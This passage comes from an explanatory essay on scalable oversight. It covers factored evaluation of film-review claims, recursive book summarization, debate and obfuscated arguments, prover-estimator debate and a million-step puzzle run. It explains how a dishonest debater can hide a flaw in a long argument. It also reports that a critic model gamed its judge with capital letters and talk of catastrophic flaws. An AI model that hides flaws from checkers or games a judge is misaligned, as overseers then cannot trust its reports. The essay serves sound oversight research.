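The analysis covers 49 reviews, 24 with a true main claim and 25 with a false one, and 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When they had to guess, they got 20 of 51 right. For the versions with arguments, the results depend heavily on the percentile and the cutoff, and the researchers chose both after seeing the data. For each depth, they looked for the setting that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80 percent of accepted claims true. The first three rows of the table show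 those settings, and the last three show other settings at depth 2.

| Depth | Percentile | Cutoff | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.59 |
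| 2 | 50th | 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.55 |

The counts in the first two rows come from all 51 trees the experts built, and those in the last three follow from the published rates. Accuracy is the share of all claims, true and false, that the method classified correctly.

An accuracy of 0.69 means 34 claims out of 49. Someone flipping a coin would do that well only about once in 200 tries, but this was the best of many possible settings, so it overstates how well the method would do on new reviews. Coin flipping would match the 0.59 in the fifth row about one time in eight. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 33 correct out of 51 at depth 1 to 34 out of 49 at depth 2, even though some judges at depth 2 could also read more text. The researchers said they couldn't tell whether the two depths really differ.

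The numbers are unstable because the judges disagreed so much. On a single step, some were nearly sure of a claim that others thought was almost certainly false. The judges also tended to believe what they read: on most steps their average credence was above 50 percent, even for claims that the experts had made up to be false. Averaging more judges wouldn't have removed this bias, just as adding copies of Hannah doesn't remove an error they all share. The researchers compensated by giving more weight to the skeptical judges. In the best setting at depth 2, the combined number was nearly that of the most skeptical judge on each step.

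Some steps had four judges and others had more, and a step with more judges is more likely to have one who dismisses it. If each judge has a 5 percent chance of dismissing a sound step, four judges will reject it 19 percent of the time and twelve judges 46 percent of the time. The researchers listed the uneven number of judgments among the flaws they wanted to fix.

### What one weak step does to a true claim

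The researchers required every step to pass because they cared most about not accepting false claims and were willing to lose some true ones. They lose more true claims as the number of steps grows. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, so if each panel passes a sound step nine times in ten, a true claim gets through only about 64 percent of the time (0.9⁴·²).

Deeper trees don't automatically make up for this by catching more false claims. Suppose a false claim has one bad step, which the panel passes 30 percent of the time, and its other steps are sound. The claim is accepted with probability 0.3 × 0.9³·², or 21 percent. With equal numbers of true and false claims, three quarters of the accepted ones are true. Each additional sound step multiplies the probability of accepting a true claim and that of accepting a false one by 0.9, so the share stays at three quarters while fewer claims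 are accepted.

Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree would one day reliably judge more claims than a depth-2 tree could. If every claim in a depth-5 tree had as many parts as in the experiment, the tree would contain about 152 steps. If panels passed 90 percent of sound steps, a true claim would get through about once in nine million tries. To match the small trees' 64 percent, panels would have to pass 99.7 percent of sound steps. Deeper trees can still help, but only if dividing the argument into 36 times as many steps makes panels roughly 36 times less likely to reject a sound one.

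Hannah doesn't have to use this rule. A copy who has four reasons for a conclusion and learns that one is doubtful can ask whether the other three are enough. The strict rule suits an argument in which every part is essential, like a proof, but it is too harsh when the parts are separate evidence for the same conclusion. A copy who weighs the parts herself rejects fewer true conclusions but sometimes accepts a flawed argument.

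### Quotations that mislead

The researchers then read the individual failures from the setting in the fifth row. They counted nine false claims that the method had accepted, although their published rates fit eight.

One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were accurate. The reviewer wrote that the "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and that the film "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these lines will reasonably think of teenagers, but the reviewer was complaining about adults in their twenties who behave like children. Several remarks elsewhere in the review make this fairly clear, including one that a member of the group has graduated from college.

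The second expert could answer with quotations, but each judge saw only 200 characters of them from a review of perhaps 5,000, and the evidence against the claim was scattered. Suppose a judge who sees the supporting quotations is 75 percent confident in the claim, and someone who reads the whole review is 8 percent confident. The rest of the review then lowers the odds by a factor of about 35. If four separate hints contribute equally, each lowers the odds by a factor of about 2.4. There isn't room to quote all four, and a judge who sees only one of them will still be 55 percent confident.

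The experiment is relevant to the earlier suggestion that copies in Hannah's tree could keep a finding from drifting by quoting the decisive sentence word for word. Quoting preserves the wording but not the meaning. Suppose a copy finds "I'd give anything to be rid of these glasses" in Hannah's diary and passes it up unchanged. Hannah wrote it on the afternoon she sat on them, and the next forty pages hardly mention them. No copy higher up can know this unless she reads the diary too.

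In the other example, every smaller claim could be true and the main claim still false. The claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world even though China had banned the film. Four smaller claims supported it:

- the reviewer stresses the film's political statements about Chinese history;
- the reviewer stresses its criticism of Chinese Communism;
- the reviewer describes its politically charged reception;
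- the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of these quotations shows what the reviewer was glad about, though the conclusion seems obvious on a quick reading. He wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges overlooked the gap. The second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and the review has no sentence saying that an argument about it is missing a step.

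Missing evidence of this kind contributed to eight of the nine failures. In eight, a single step was too hard for the judge, and most had both problems. The researchers proposed letting the second expert make claims as well as quote, and splitting the hard steps further, but had not tested either remedy. Further splitting might not have helped with the Chinese film, because the flaw was in how the parts fitted together and only the judge of the top step could have seen it. The experts in this experiment were not trying to exploit such gaps, unlike the dishonest expert in the earlier game. An expert who wanted to hide a flaw could presumably place it where no judge would look.

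The method also rejected twelve true claims. For six of them, the evidence was too indirect to fit in a small tree. A critic who admires a strange film may describe its scenes for two paragraphs without calling it original. One review described a decent woman's bad week, with a racist at work, a driver whose truck spews smoke, and a stranger who gives away the plot of the book she is reading. The paragraph as a whole gives a favorable impression of the film, but no single sentence does. Similarly, Hannah could explain her dread of the operation in an evening's conversation, but there may be no single line that a copy could quote to prove it.

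Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve rejections. For instance, the experts chose ambiguous claims or made the smaller claims more specific than the review justified. The corresponding error in a tree of copies is a badly phrased question, which the copy who receives it can't fix by being careful.

### Strangers in place of copies

All these people differed from one another, so some of their problems were worse than Hannah's would be. The relay players had different levels of skill and didn't know whether to trust a stranger's code. Copies of one person would know exactly how good the previous programmer was, and Shlegeris had expected the game to go faster among people with the same style. But copies would still have to spend some time working out what the previous one had done. One relay player compared the game to returning to his own project after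 a break, when he had to work out what he had done if his notes didn't give the next step.

If the judges were copies of Hannah, they would probably disagree less about a step than strangers would, so the choice of percentile would matter less. But the best settings worked by relying on whichever judge was most doubtful. If one copy takes "kids" to mean teenagers, the others probably will too, leaving no doubter to rely on.

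Neither experiment tested a deep tree. The relay was a chain in which no one had to split the task, and the claim trees had at most two levels, with one to five steps in each argument. The people who built the trees worked for Ought, knew the experiment's purpose, and were told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. This probably made the task easier than it would be for an arbitrary question, but the results were still mixed.

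The experiments also didn't test whether values survive delegation. A puzzle has one right answer, and film claims were judged against what a careful reader took the review to mean. The claim about the Chinese film comes closest to a test of values, because judges who accepted it recognized the reviewer's enthusiasm but were wrong about what it was for. A copy of Hannah could make the same mistake if she read that Hannah was happy for a friend who had the operation and concluded that Hannah wanted it too. But the judges were describing another person's attitude, and nobody compared a group's recommendation with what one of its members would have endorsed after long thought.

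Ought did not run the larger experiments it had promised. After the January 2020 report, it turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant. In a public question session in August 2022, Ought said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether the task needed to be simpler or the method didn't work. They said their findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task.

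Elicit kept the idea of splitting questions but applied it to narrower ones. To find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who got the real treatment, the system could ask about each group separately. For the patients, it could ask whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs mention placebos, and finally whether a particular paragraph says there was one. A model can answer that last question from the paragraph alone, and a person who doubts the answer can read the same paragraph.

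## Summarizing whole books through a tree of partial summaries

To check a summary of a novel, a person has to read the novel. The labelers OpenAI hired to write and judge summaries needed over twelve hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarize it. OpenAI's alignment team, which Christiano and Leike managed, chose the task because it wanted to train a model on human judgments of work that takes too long to judge directly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split the work into a tree of short jobs, each about fifty times quicker than reading and summarizing a whole book. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented this as the first large-scale experiment in extending alignment techniques to tasks that take this long to judge.

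### From two hundred passages to one summary

The model was a version of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens (word pieces), or about 1,500 words. A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined ten to thirteen of these summaries, and the model summarized the result. They repeated this step with up to eight summaries at a time until a single text of at most 384 tokens remained. An average book had about 200 passages on the lowest level, 20 nodes above them, two or three above those, and the root.

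A passage from chapter 20 makes little sense to a reader who hasn't seen the first nineteen, so the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. Information therefore moved only forward through the book and up the tree, so a node that summarized chapter 2 couldn't learn what happened in chapter 30.

Labelers first wrote summaries for some of the nodes, and the model learned to imitate them. It then wrote several summaries for the same node, and labelers chose the better of each pair. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward for the first. They began with passages from the openings of books, added the node directly above those passages, and later trained on the whole tree. A single model did every task at every level, which makes the tree a reasonable stand-in for copies of one person. Unlike a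 copy in HCH, the model couldn't ask questions at any node, because the program did all the dividing.

Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. The reward for a node also depended only on its own summary, so a node that left out a clue essential to the plot received no penalty when the final summary made no sense.

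### Good marks at each node, poor ones for the book

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. GPT-3 could not have seen these books in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's summaries and the model's from 1 to 7. The human summaries averaged about 6. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15 percent received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

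Summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level of the tree, where labelers compared each summary with its own input. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulate from level to level. If each summary kept 90 percent of what matters in its input, every summary would deserve a good score, but only about 66 percent would be left after four rounds.

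The labelers complained most often that the model mixed up the characters, and second most often that it couldn't pick out what was important. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. The model also dwelt on early events and sometimes chose a quotation that misrepresented someone, such as a character who was hiding his identity. Moving the points at which the program cut the text changed the final summary considerably, so what the summary included depended partly on which sentences fell in the same passage.

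Training on the model's own output also caused trouble, because whenever the model changed, the higher nodes received summaries unlike the ones they had been trained on. The researchers did not measure this effect systematically, but they found that more training on the lowest level improved the summaries one level up. Training on the whole tree was no better than training on the first group of passages and the node above it. The last and most heavily trained whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug.

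Labelers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. People can't train a node well if they can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so the failure rate probably rises toward the root, where mistakes do the most damage, rather than being the same ε for every copy, as the earlier calculations assumed. Repeated rewards also led the model to often open summaries with "[X] reflects". To limit such effects, the researchers started each round of reinforcement learning from the latest model trained on human-written summaries.

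### The left-handed doctor

Wu and colleagues expected the tree to miss details whose importance only becomes clear later, as in a mystery. In an invented example, a doctor on page 12 lights a match with his left hand while the family quarrels over a will. The node that summarizes this page has room for about a hundred words, so it keeps the quarrel and leaves out the match. On the last page, the inspector finds that the killer was left-handed, and the book ends without naming him. A reader who remembers page 12 can identify the killer. The root can't, even though it receives an accurate account of the inspector's discovery, and neither can any node between the root and page 12. Having three nodes vote on the summary of page 12 wouldn't help, because leaving out the match was the right choice given the information available to them.

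A theme can disappear in the same way even if it runs through the whole book. The researchers' example is a slow buildup of love or resentment, in which each sign is too small for a chapter summary. Suppose 40 of the 200 passages contain such a sign, and each level has a 10 percent chance of keeping any given sign. A sign has to survive three rounds of summarizing to reach the root, so the chance that any of the 40 does is about 4 percent. A duel that occurs once but has a 95 percent chance of being kept at each level reaches the root 86 percent of the time.

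Missing context also produced false statements. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model, working from one passage, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage.

A published summary of the first Harry Potter book contains two errors that fit this pattern. In it, Harry's parents died in a car crash, and Harry "realizes" that his teacher Snape wants to steal the Philosopher's Stone. The crash is a lie Harry's aunt and uncle told him, and Snape was protecting the Stone from another teacher. Harry believes both claims until later chapters show they are false. The researchers did not trace where either error entered the tree. The model had learned some of the story in training, since it used Voldemort's name even when summarizing a version of the book that renamed him, but it still repeated the lie about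 the crash.

### Deciding what matters before knowing the ending

A reader can catch a wrong date in a summary by looking it up, but she can't notice an omission if she sees only the summary. Even if every sentence is true, the choice of what to include can steer her, as Armstrong feared, without anyone intending it.

Suppose copies of Hannah summarize ten years of her diary to find out how she feels about risking her sight. In the early years she often writes "Read to Grandpa", and the copies drop these lines as routine. In the eighth year, she mentions in passing that he had been blind since an operation. The hours she spent reading to him may be the best evidence of what sight means to her, but the copies reading the early years couldn't have known that. They applied Hannah's values sensibly to the pages they saw, but the summary was still distorted because the importance of those lines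 depended on one that a different copy was reading.

It helps to tell the lower nodes what the summary is for. In a small side experiment, Wu and colleagues used their trees to answer questions about books and film scripts. With general summaries, they judged that 10 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the final text. When they gave every node the question, the number rose to 29. This method requires running the whole tree again for each question, and it only helps someone who knows what to ask. Hannah could have her copies look for remarks about eyesight, but she might not think to mention her grandfather.

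The researchers also wanted labelers and higher nodes to consult the original text, which could have exposed contradictions between summaries, but GPT-3 couldn't read enough at once. They cautioned that it is much easier to agree on what makes a good summary than on what makes good behavior. Their experiment therefore shows how a tree three levels deep loses information that readers of the whole book consider important, but not whether a tree would preserve one person's values.

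### Merging summaries with the source at hand

Newer models can read a whole novel in one pass, which raises the question of whether anyone still needs a tree. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three ways in which dividing a text can lower the quality of the result. The split can break connections between parts, the models reading the parts can make mistakes, and the model merging their reports can combine them badly. If ρ is the share of the ideal score that survives each source of loss,

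ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(model).

If the split preserves 70 percent and the other two factors are 90 percent each, the system keeps about 57 percent. Perfect models would raise this to 70 percent at most. The loss of the doctor's match comes from the split, so better nodes can't repair it.

How much information is lost by splitting a task depends on what has to be reported from each part. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one half contains 4 and 5 while the other contains 6 and 8. Reporting only the smallest number from each half gives 6 instead of 5. Reporting the two smallest from each half always works. But whoever writes the instructions has to know the final question first, and nobody can write such a rule for everything that might turn out to matter in a diary.

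Xu and colleagues also proved that dividing a text beats using a single reader once the text is long enough, provided that the single reader's losses grow faster than linearly with length and the losses per part stay bounded. In their tests, mostly with models from 2024, accuracy at looking up facts dropped rapidly beyond some tens of thousands of tokens, and weaker models working on parts often beat a stronger one reading everything. The theorem only compares the two methods, so the divided system may still do badly on long texts, because its losses can also keep growing with length.

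*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) is the closest later counterpart to OpenAI's experiment. Ou and Lapata summarized 194 recent books and 151 sets of court documents with Meta's Llama 3.1 models, both in one pass and by merging summaries of 8,000-token parts. In some versions, the higher levels also received sentences from the original text. The table gives their results for the larger model. The scores in the middle columns measure, out of 100, how well the facts in a summary match those in an expert's summary. The last column comes from a manual check of a single novel.

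| Method | Books | Court documents | Correct claims, one novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the text | 35.2 | 41.5 | 60.0% |
| Merging summaries | 42.2 | 48.2 | 59.1% |
| Merging summaries, with original sentences | 45.6 | 49.7 | 72.7% |
| Merging original sentences only | 23.5 | 42.7 | 48.8% |

Merging covered more of what the experts considered important than a single pass did, though the researchers had to shorten texts over 128,000 tokens for the single pass, and the average book was longer than that. Original sentences helped most as a supplement, and on their own they made the book summaries much worse because they filled the space with casual dialogue and description. In a related problem, accurate quotations misled Ought's judges. Ou and Lapata still found that a quarter of the claims in their best summary of the novel were wrong or absent from the book.

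Selecting passages works better when the question is known. *BooookScore* (2023) reports that merged summaries are more coherent than a running summary that a model keeps updating, but may contain less detail. A system that goes back to the text for each question avoids this trade-off. In *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026), a model answered 81 percent of 179 questions correctly from passages that made up about a quarter of each article. This result was statistically indistinguishable from reading the whole article, though the articles were only 5,000 to 7,000 tokens long.

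### What a reader of the whole book leaves out

A model can drop details even when it reads the whole book. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave eight models questions about 16 novels with the full text available. The models recalled the finest details least well, and their recall also depended on where in the book the information was.

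To study which parts of a book models emphasize, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarize 150 older novels, sometimes from the full text and sometimes from only the title and author. They matched each sentence to the chapters it described and compared the results with the plot summaries on Wikipedia. The human summaries left out 22 percent of chapters on average, and the strongest models left out a similar share, 17 percent for GPT 5.4 and 24 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models left out between 29 and 45 percent.

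Most of the models, though, gave more weight to the end of the novel than people did, and having the full text strengthened this bias. OpenAI's tree instead dwelt too much on early events. A model that read Hannah's whole diary would connect the lines about her grandfather, but it might still give too much weight to her last few months.

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. The summaries based on the text were usually rated higher, but for *Ulysses*, *Hamlet* and a few other famous books, the ones from memory often were. Models did the rating, so human readers might have disagreed.

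The loss from short reading windows has therefore shrunk, but it is unknown how much a tree would lose today, because none of these studies had the strongest recent models summarize the same novels both ways. A model that reads better must also still choose what to keep. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), which did not cover fiction, tested this choice by having models write summaries of different lengths and checking which questions could still be answered from each one. The models were highly consistent and largely agreed with one another about what was important, but agreed only weakly with people.

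## Long arguments whose flaw no single checker can find

The copies who summarized Hannah's diary dropped the lines about her grandfather. A tree can also mislead her without leaving anything out, if the argument is too long for anyone to check in full. Researchers ran into this problem while testing debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 for judging answers that a person can't judge alone. Two debaters defend different answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer held up better.

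*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates that people held over physics problems. The judges had to pass a short reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they couldn't solve the problems themselves. In each round, the debaters broke their answers into smaller claims and objected to each other's claims, and the next round dealt with only one of the disputed claims. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

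If every claim splits in two, 20 rounds of debate lead from the original question to one step of an argument with about a million steps. The judge examines only that step. The researchers hoped this would be enough because an honest debater would steer the debate toward a false step, but she can do that only if she knows where one is.

### Knowing that something is wrong but not where

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick a number X and claim that no prime factor is smaller than X and none is larger. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But if she could say which one in every round, she could find the factors, a problem so hard that encryption relies on its difficulty.

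Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. The physics problems worried them more. As far as they could tell, for any of the problems they were studying, a debater could defend a wrong answer with an argument that looked like an honest one.

To build such an argument, the debater picks a related claim that would support her answer and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. She then argues that the claim is true and that her answer follows from it, and defends each of these statements in the same way. In formal logic, this method hides the flaw perfectly. To defend a false statement F, she picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and it is equally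 likely to be either. Splitting both again gives four claims, with exactly one false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and an opponent who is certain that F is false can only give each claim a 0.8 percent chance of being the false one.

Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other physics experts could find the flaws. Their examples show that a skilled person can build such arguments, but not how often an AI system would.

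### A hundred steps at 99.5 percent

Suppose an argument depends on all of its 100 steps, and each step is independently 99.5 percent likely to be true. The chance that they all hold is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. But a judge who examines one step will find it sound 199 times out of 200, and an opponent has no reason to challenge one step rather than another.

The 61 percent figure assumes that the steps are independent. The conclusion is 99.5 percent likely if the steps are either all true or all false, but only 50 percent likely if no two can be false at once. In the logic example, each of the 128 claims is 99.2 percent likely, and multiplying those figures gives 37 percent, but the chance that all the claims are true is zero.

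Every step of an honest argument of the same length may be true while the debaters are only 99.5 percent sure of each. The dishonest opponent can then say that the argument probably has a flaw she can't locate, exactly as an honest opponent would say about a false argument. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, she will miss a single bad step 80 percent of the time, so finding nothing wrong raises her confidence in the conclusion only from 61 to 66 percent.

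Honest arguments in the physics debates got this long. Barnes and Christiano laid out less than half of each of two arguments and already had about 30 claims in each. At the bottom of the tree, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to rule for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

They concluded that people can trust a long argument only if random checks would turn up a flaw. The argument has to be short enough for such checks to work, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn it. They believed many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may be rightly 90 percent sure of an answer because she has solved hundreds of similar problems, even though an explanation that a layperson could check step by step would be enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes the same point about AI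 systems, whose computations may be far too long to write out in a form people can check, even if the system's own version is short.

### The same flaw in a tree of copies

Barnes and Christiano thought that what they called obfuscated arguments might limit amplification as well as debate. When a reader asked how, they replied that the counterpart in amplification is a tree that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. People can't always tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

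This can happen even if every copy of Hannah is honest. Suppose a general screening test suggests that she has some disorder that rules out the operation, but doesn't show which one. A copy lists 100 disorders and gives one to each of 100 further copies. Each reads for an hour and reports that the disorder she was given is very unlikely. The copy above concludes that Hannah can have the surgery, which is wrong even though every report is reasonable. Another level of copies would make each question smaller and each report more reassuring, while adding more reports that could contain the mistake.

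An ideal tree has one advantage over a debate: some copy works on every step, whereas a debate follows a single path. If an hour is enough to recognize the flaw, the copy who has that step will probably find it and can report it upward. This advantage disappears when the copies can only be nearly sure about their steps, or when a trained model replaces a whole branch and answers directly, without anyone carrying out the steps.

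Small doubts also get lost as answers move up the tree. Suppose a conclusion depends on all 243 facts at the bottom of a five-level tree with a branching of three, and each fact is 99.5 percent likely. Every copy who receives three answers marked "very likely" marks her own answer "very likely". The root then reads "very likely", although the chance that all the facts hold is about 30 percent. With one level fewer, the chance would be 67 percent, and she would read the same words. Every copy on the bottom level has judged her own fact correctly, whereas in the earlier calculations whole nodes failed independently. The copies could pass up exact probabilities instead, but then Hannah would have to doubt many true conclusions as well.

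Small judgments about what matters can also add up to a distortion of Hannah's values. Suppose 50 copies each study a different way the operation could blind her. Each finds a risk of one in 10,000 and, as Hannah would, leaves it out of her report as too small to mention. Together the risks come to about one in 200, which Hannah would refuse. A checker who reviewed any one report would find no mistake, because they would agree that its risk was negligible.

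### An opponent who only gives probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits her answer into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and says which. The next round is about that sub-claim.

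Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, an opponent who had to pick the false part would miss it nine times in ten. Under the new rules, the estimator instead gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks a part at random and claims 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 when the part is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. She is right nine times in ten, so her average gain is zero.

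In every round except the last, the prover also scores by predicting in which direction the estimator's probabilities for the parts disagree with the one he gave for the whole claim. A human judges only the final small claim. The stakes rise from round to round, so an estimator who lies early loses more when the lie is exposed than he gained by it.

The proof depends on stability, which measures how easily errors in the parts of an argument make its conclusion wrong. A split has stability ρ if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do has a ρ of 4. If each study has at most a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 2 percent chance. An argument whose 100 steps must all hold has a ρ of 100, so the same chance of error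 in each step could make the conclusion wrong half the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that in a debate with d levels of splitting, an honest prover can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every part. If a prover answers only a share s of questions correctly, some estimator can limit her average payoff to about s/ρᵈ⁺¹. That estimator needs only moderately more computing power than she has, provided each claim splits into few parts, because the bound on his computation grows more than eightfold with each additional part. Training that rewards the prover should therefore push her to answer nearly all questions correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected an error in the main theorem, and this paragraph describes the July 2026 version.

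The method takes much less work than checking each step. With ten parts per claim and five levels, an opponent who picks parts at random would catch a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. If ρ is 4, training needs on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal. The advantage shrinks as ρ grows, and it disappears when every part has to hold, because ρ then equals the number of parts.

Prover-estimator debate remains safe when an argument is unstable, because an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover. It does this by rejecting unstable arguments, even true ones. Barnes commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), that the work was impressive but, in her view, didn't solve her original examples. She had wanted a way to tell a long honest argument from a long dishonest one, and refusing to trust either doesn't provide that.

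*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol that makes honesty the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the opponent does. The paper also proves that any method that uses human judgments only by asking questions and reading the answers needs at least on the order of ρᵈ queries to have a fair chance of finding a flawed sub-claim. For 128 necessary steps, combined two at a time over seven levels, that is on the order of 128 queries, so no such method can do much better than checking every step.

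### What happened when models tried it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover and estimator in debates over questions about passages several thousand words long. Larger models judged the final claims. Training barely changed the prover, which usually lost points, and the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent. In one printed debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator put nearly every probability close to 50 percent.

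Guan and Hou argue that the failure has a structural cause and is not just a matter of scale. Their evidence is thin, since they trained only models with one to eight billion parameters and list model size among the likely reasons for the failure. They also kept the trees shallow and did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol is hard to train, but not whether it would work on obfuscated arguments.

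A simpler form of debate has worked better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind, describes training a model to solve competition mathematics while a second model criticized its solutions and a third acted as judge. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap in accuracy between training on the judge's verdict alone and training on the correct answers. But the critic learned to impress the judge with capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws, and the researchers had to limit how much it could write. The experiment doesn't test obfuscation either, because a judge can read a whole competition solution.

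### What a tree without an opponent can use

Brown-Cohen and colleagues mostly proved results about a prover that would lie if lying were rewarded. Hannah's copies don't compete for points, so they mostly don't face the danger the protocol protects against. Their problem is long arguments made in good faith, which the protocol rejects if they are unstable.

Irving described amplification and debate as faster ways to evaluate a huge computation that one could in principle carry out in full. HCH is that full computation, so an ideal tree already checks every step, and neither method can make those checks more reliable.

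Hannah could still compare the parts with the whole. She could ask a copy who hasn't seen the 100 reports how likely it is that some disorder rules out the operation, given only the screening test. If that copy says 90 percent and the reports combined give 63 percent, Hannah knows something is wrong but not where. She would have to decide which estimate to believe, but she wouldn't simply trust the 100 reassuring reports.

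She could also look for arguments that hold even if some steps are wrong. Her copies could collect results for patients like her from several clinics, rather than rule out 100 problems one by one, so that one bad figure wouldn't overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that this works only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and ask whether a human judge can tell. If five clinics all quote the same manufacturer's figures, Hannah has only one piece of evidence, and five copies who each read one clinic's page can't notice the repetition.

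## Voting on each step of a million-step puzzle

Random checks rarely find a single flaw in a long argument. The alternative is to check every step extremely reliably. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that did this for a puzzle and made 1,048,575 moves in a row without a mistake. That chain is far deeper than any tree in the earlier examples, so depth alone doesn't have to make delegation fail. But the puzzle had several features that Hannah's question lacks.

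### One move per call

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, disks of different sizes start in a stack on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. When researchers asked the leading models of mid-2025 to write out every move, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and nearly always failed with more. Meyerson and colleagues used the puzzle, which a short computer program can solve, to test how long a language model can follow clear instructions without making a mistake.

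A fresh call to the model made each move. Each call received the rules, the previous move, the position of all the disks and a short strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, and the next call received these but nothing earlier. This resembles a tree with a branching factor of one, in which each copy answers one tiny question.

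The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. It got about one move in 1,000 wrong, and the rate barely changed as the number of disks grew. Over the full puzzle, that would mean about 1,000 errors. The chance of making none would be 0.999 to the power of 1,048,575, or less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. For a 95 percent chance of a perfect run without correction, the model could get at most about one move in 20 million wrong.

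### A lead of three votes

Christiano's scheme has three copies vote once. Here, the system kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other, so it spent extra calls only on moves where the answers disagreed. Suppose a single answer is correct with probability p, and all the wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case. If p is above one half, a rule that requires a lead of k votes then picks the correct answer with probability

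1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 99.9 percent, a lead of two votes leaves about one error per million decisions, and the whole run finishes without an error about 35 percent of the time. A lead of three leaves about one error per billion, and the run finishes without an error 99.9 percent of the time.

Each additional vote of lead makes errors about 1,000 times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. By the same formula, a billion steps would need a lead of four and a trillion a lead of five. The total number of calls for s steps grows in proportion to s × ln s. The full puzzle took a little over three million calls, because the first three answers settled nearly every move. o3-mini made the fewest errors per move of the commercial models the researchers tested, but they chose gpt-4.1-mini because they projected it would cost the least, and they estimated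 that this saved thousands of dollars.

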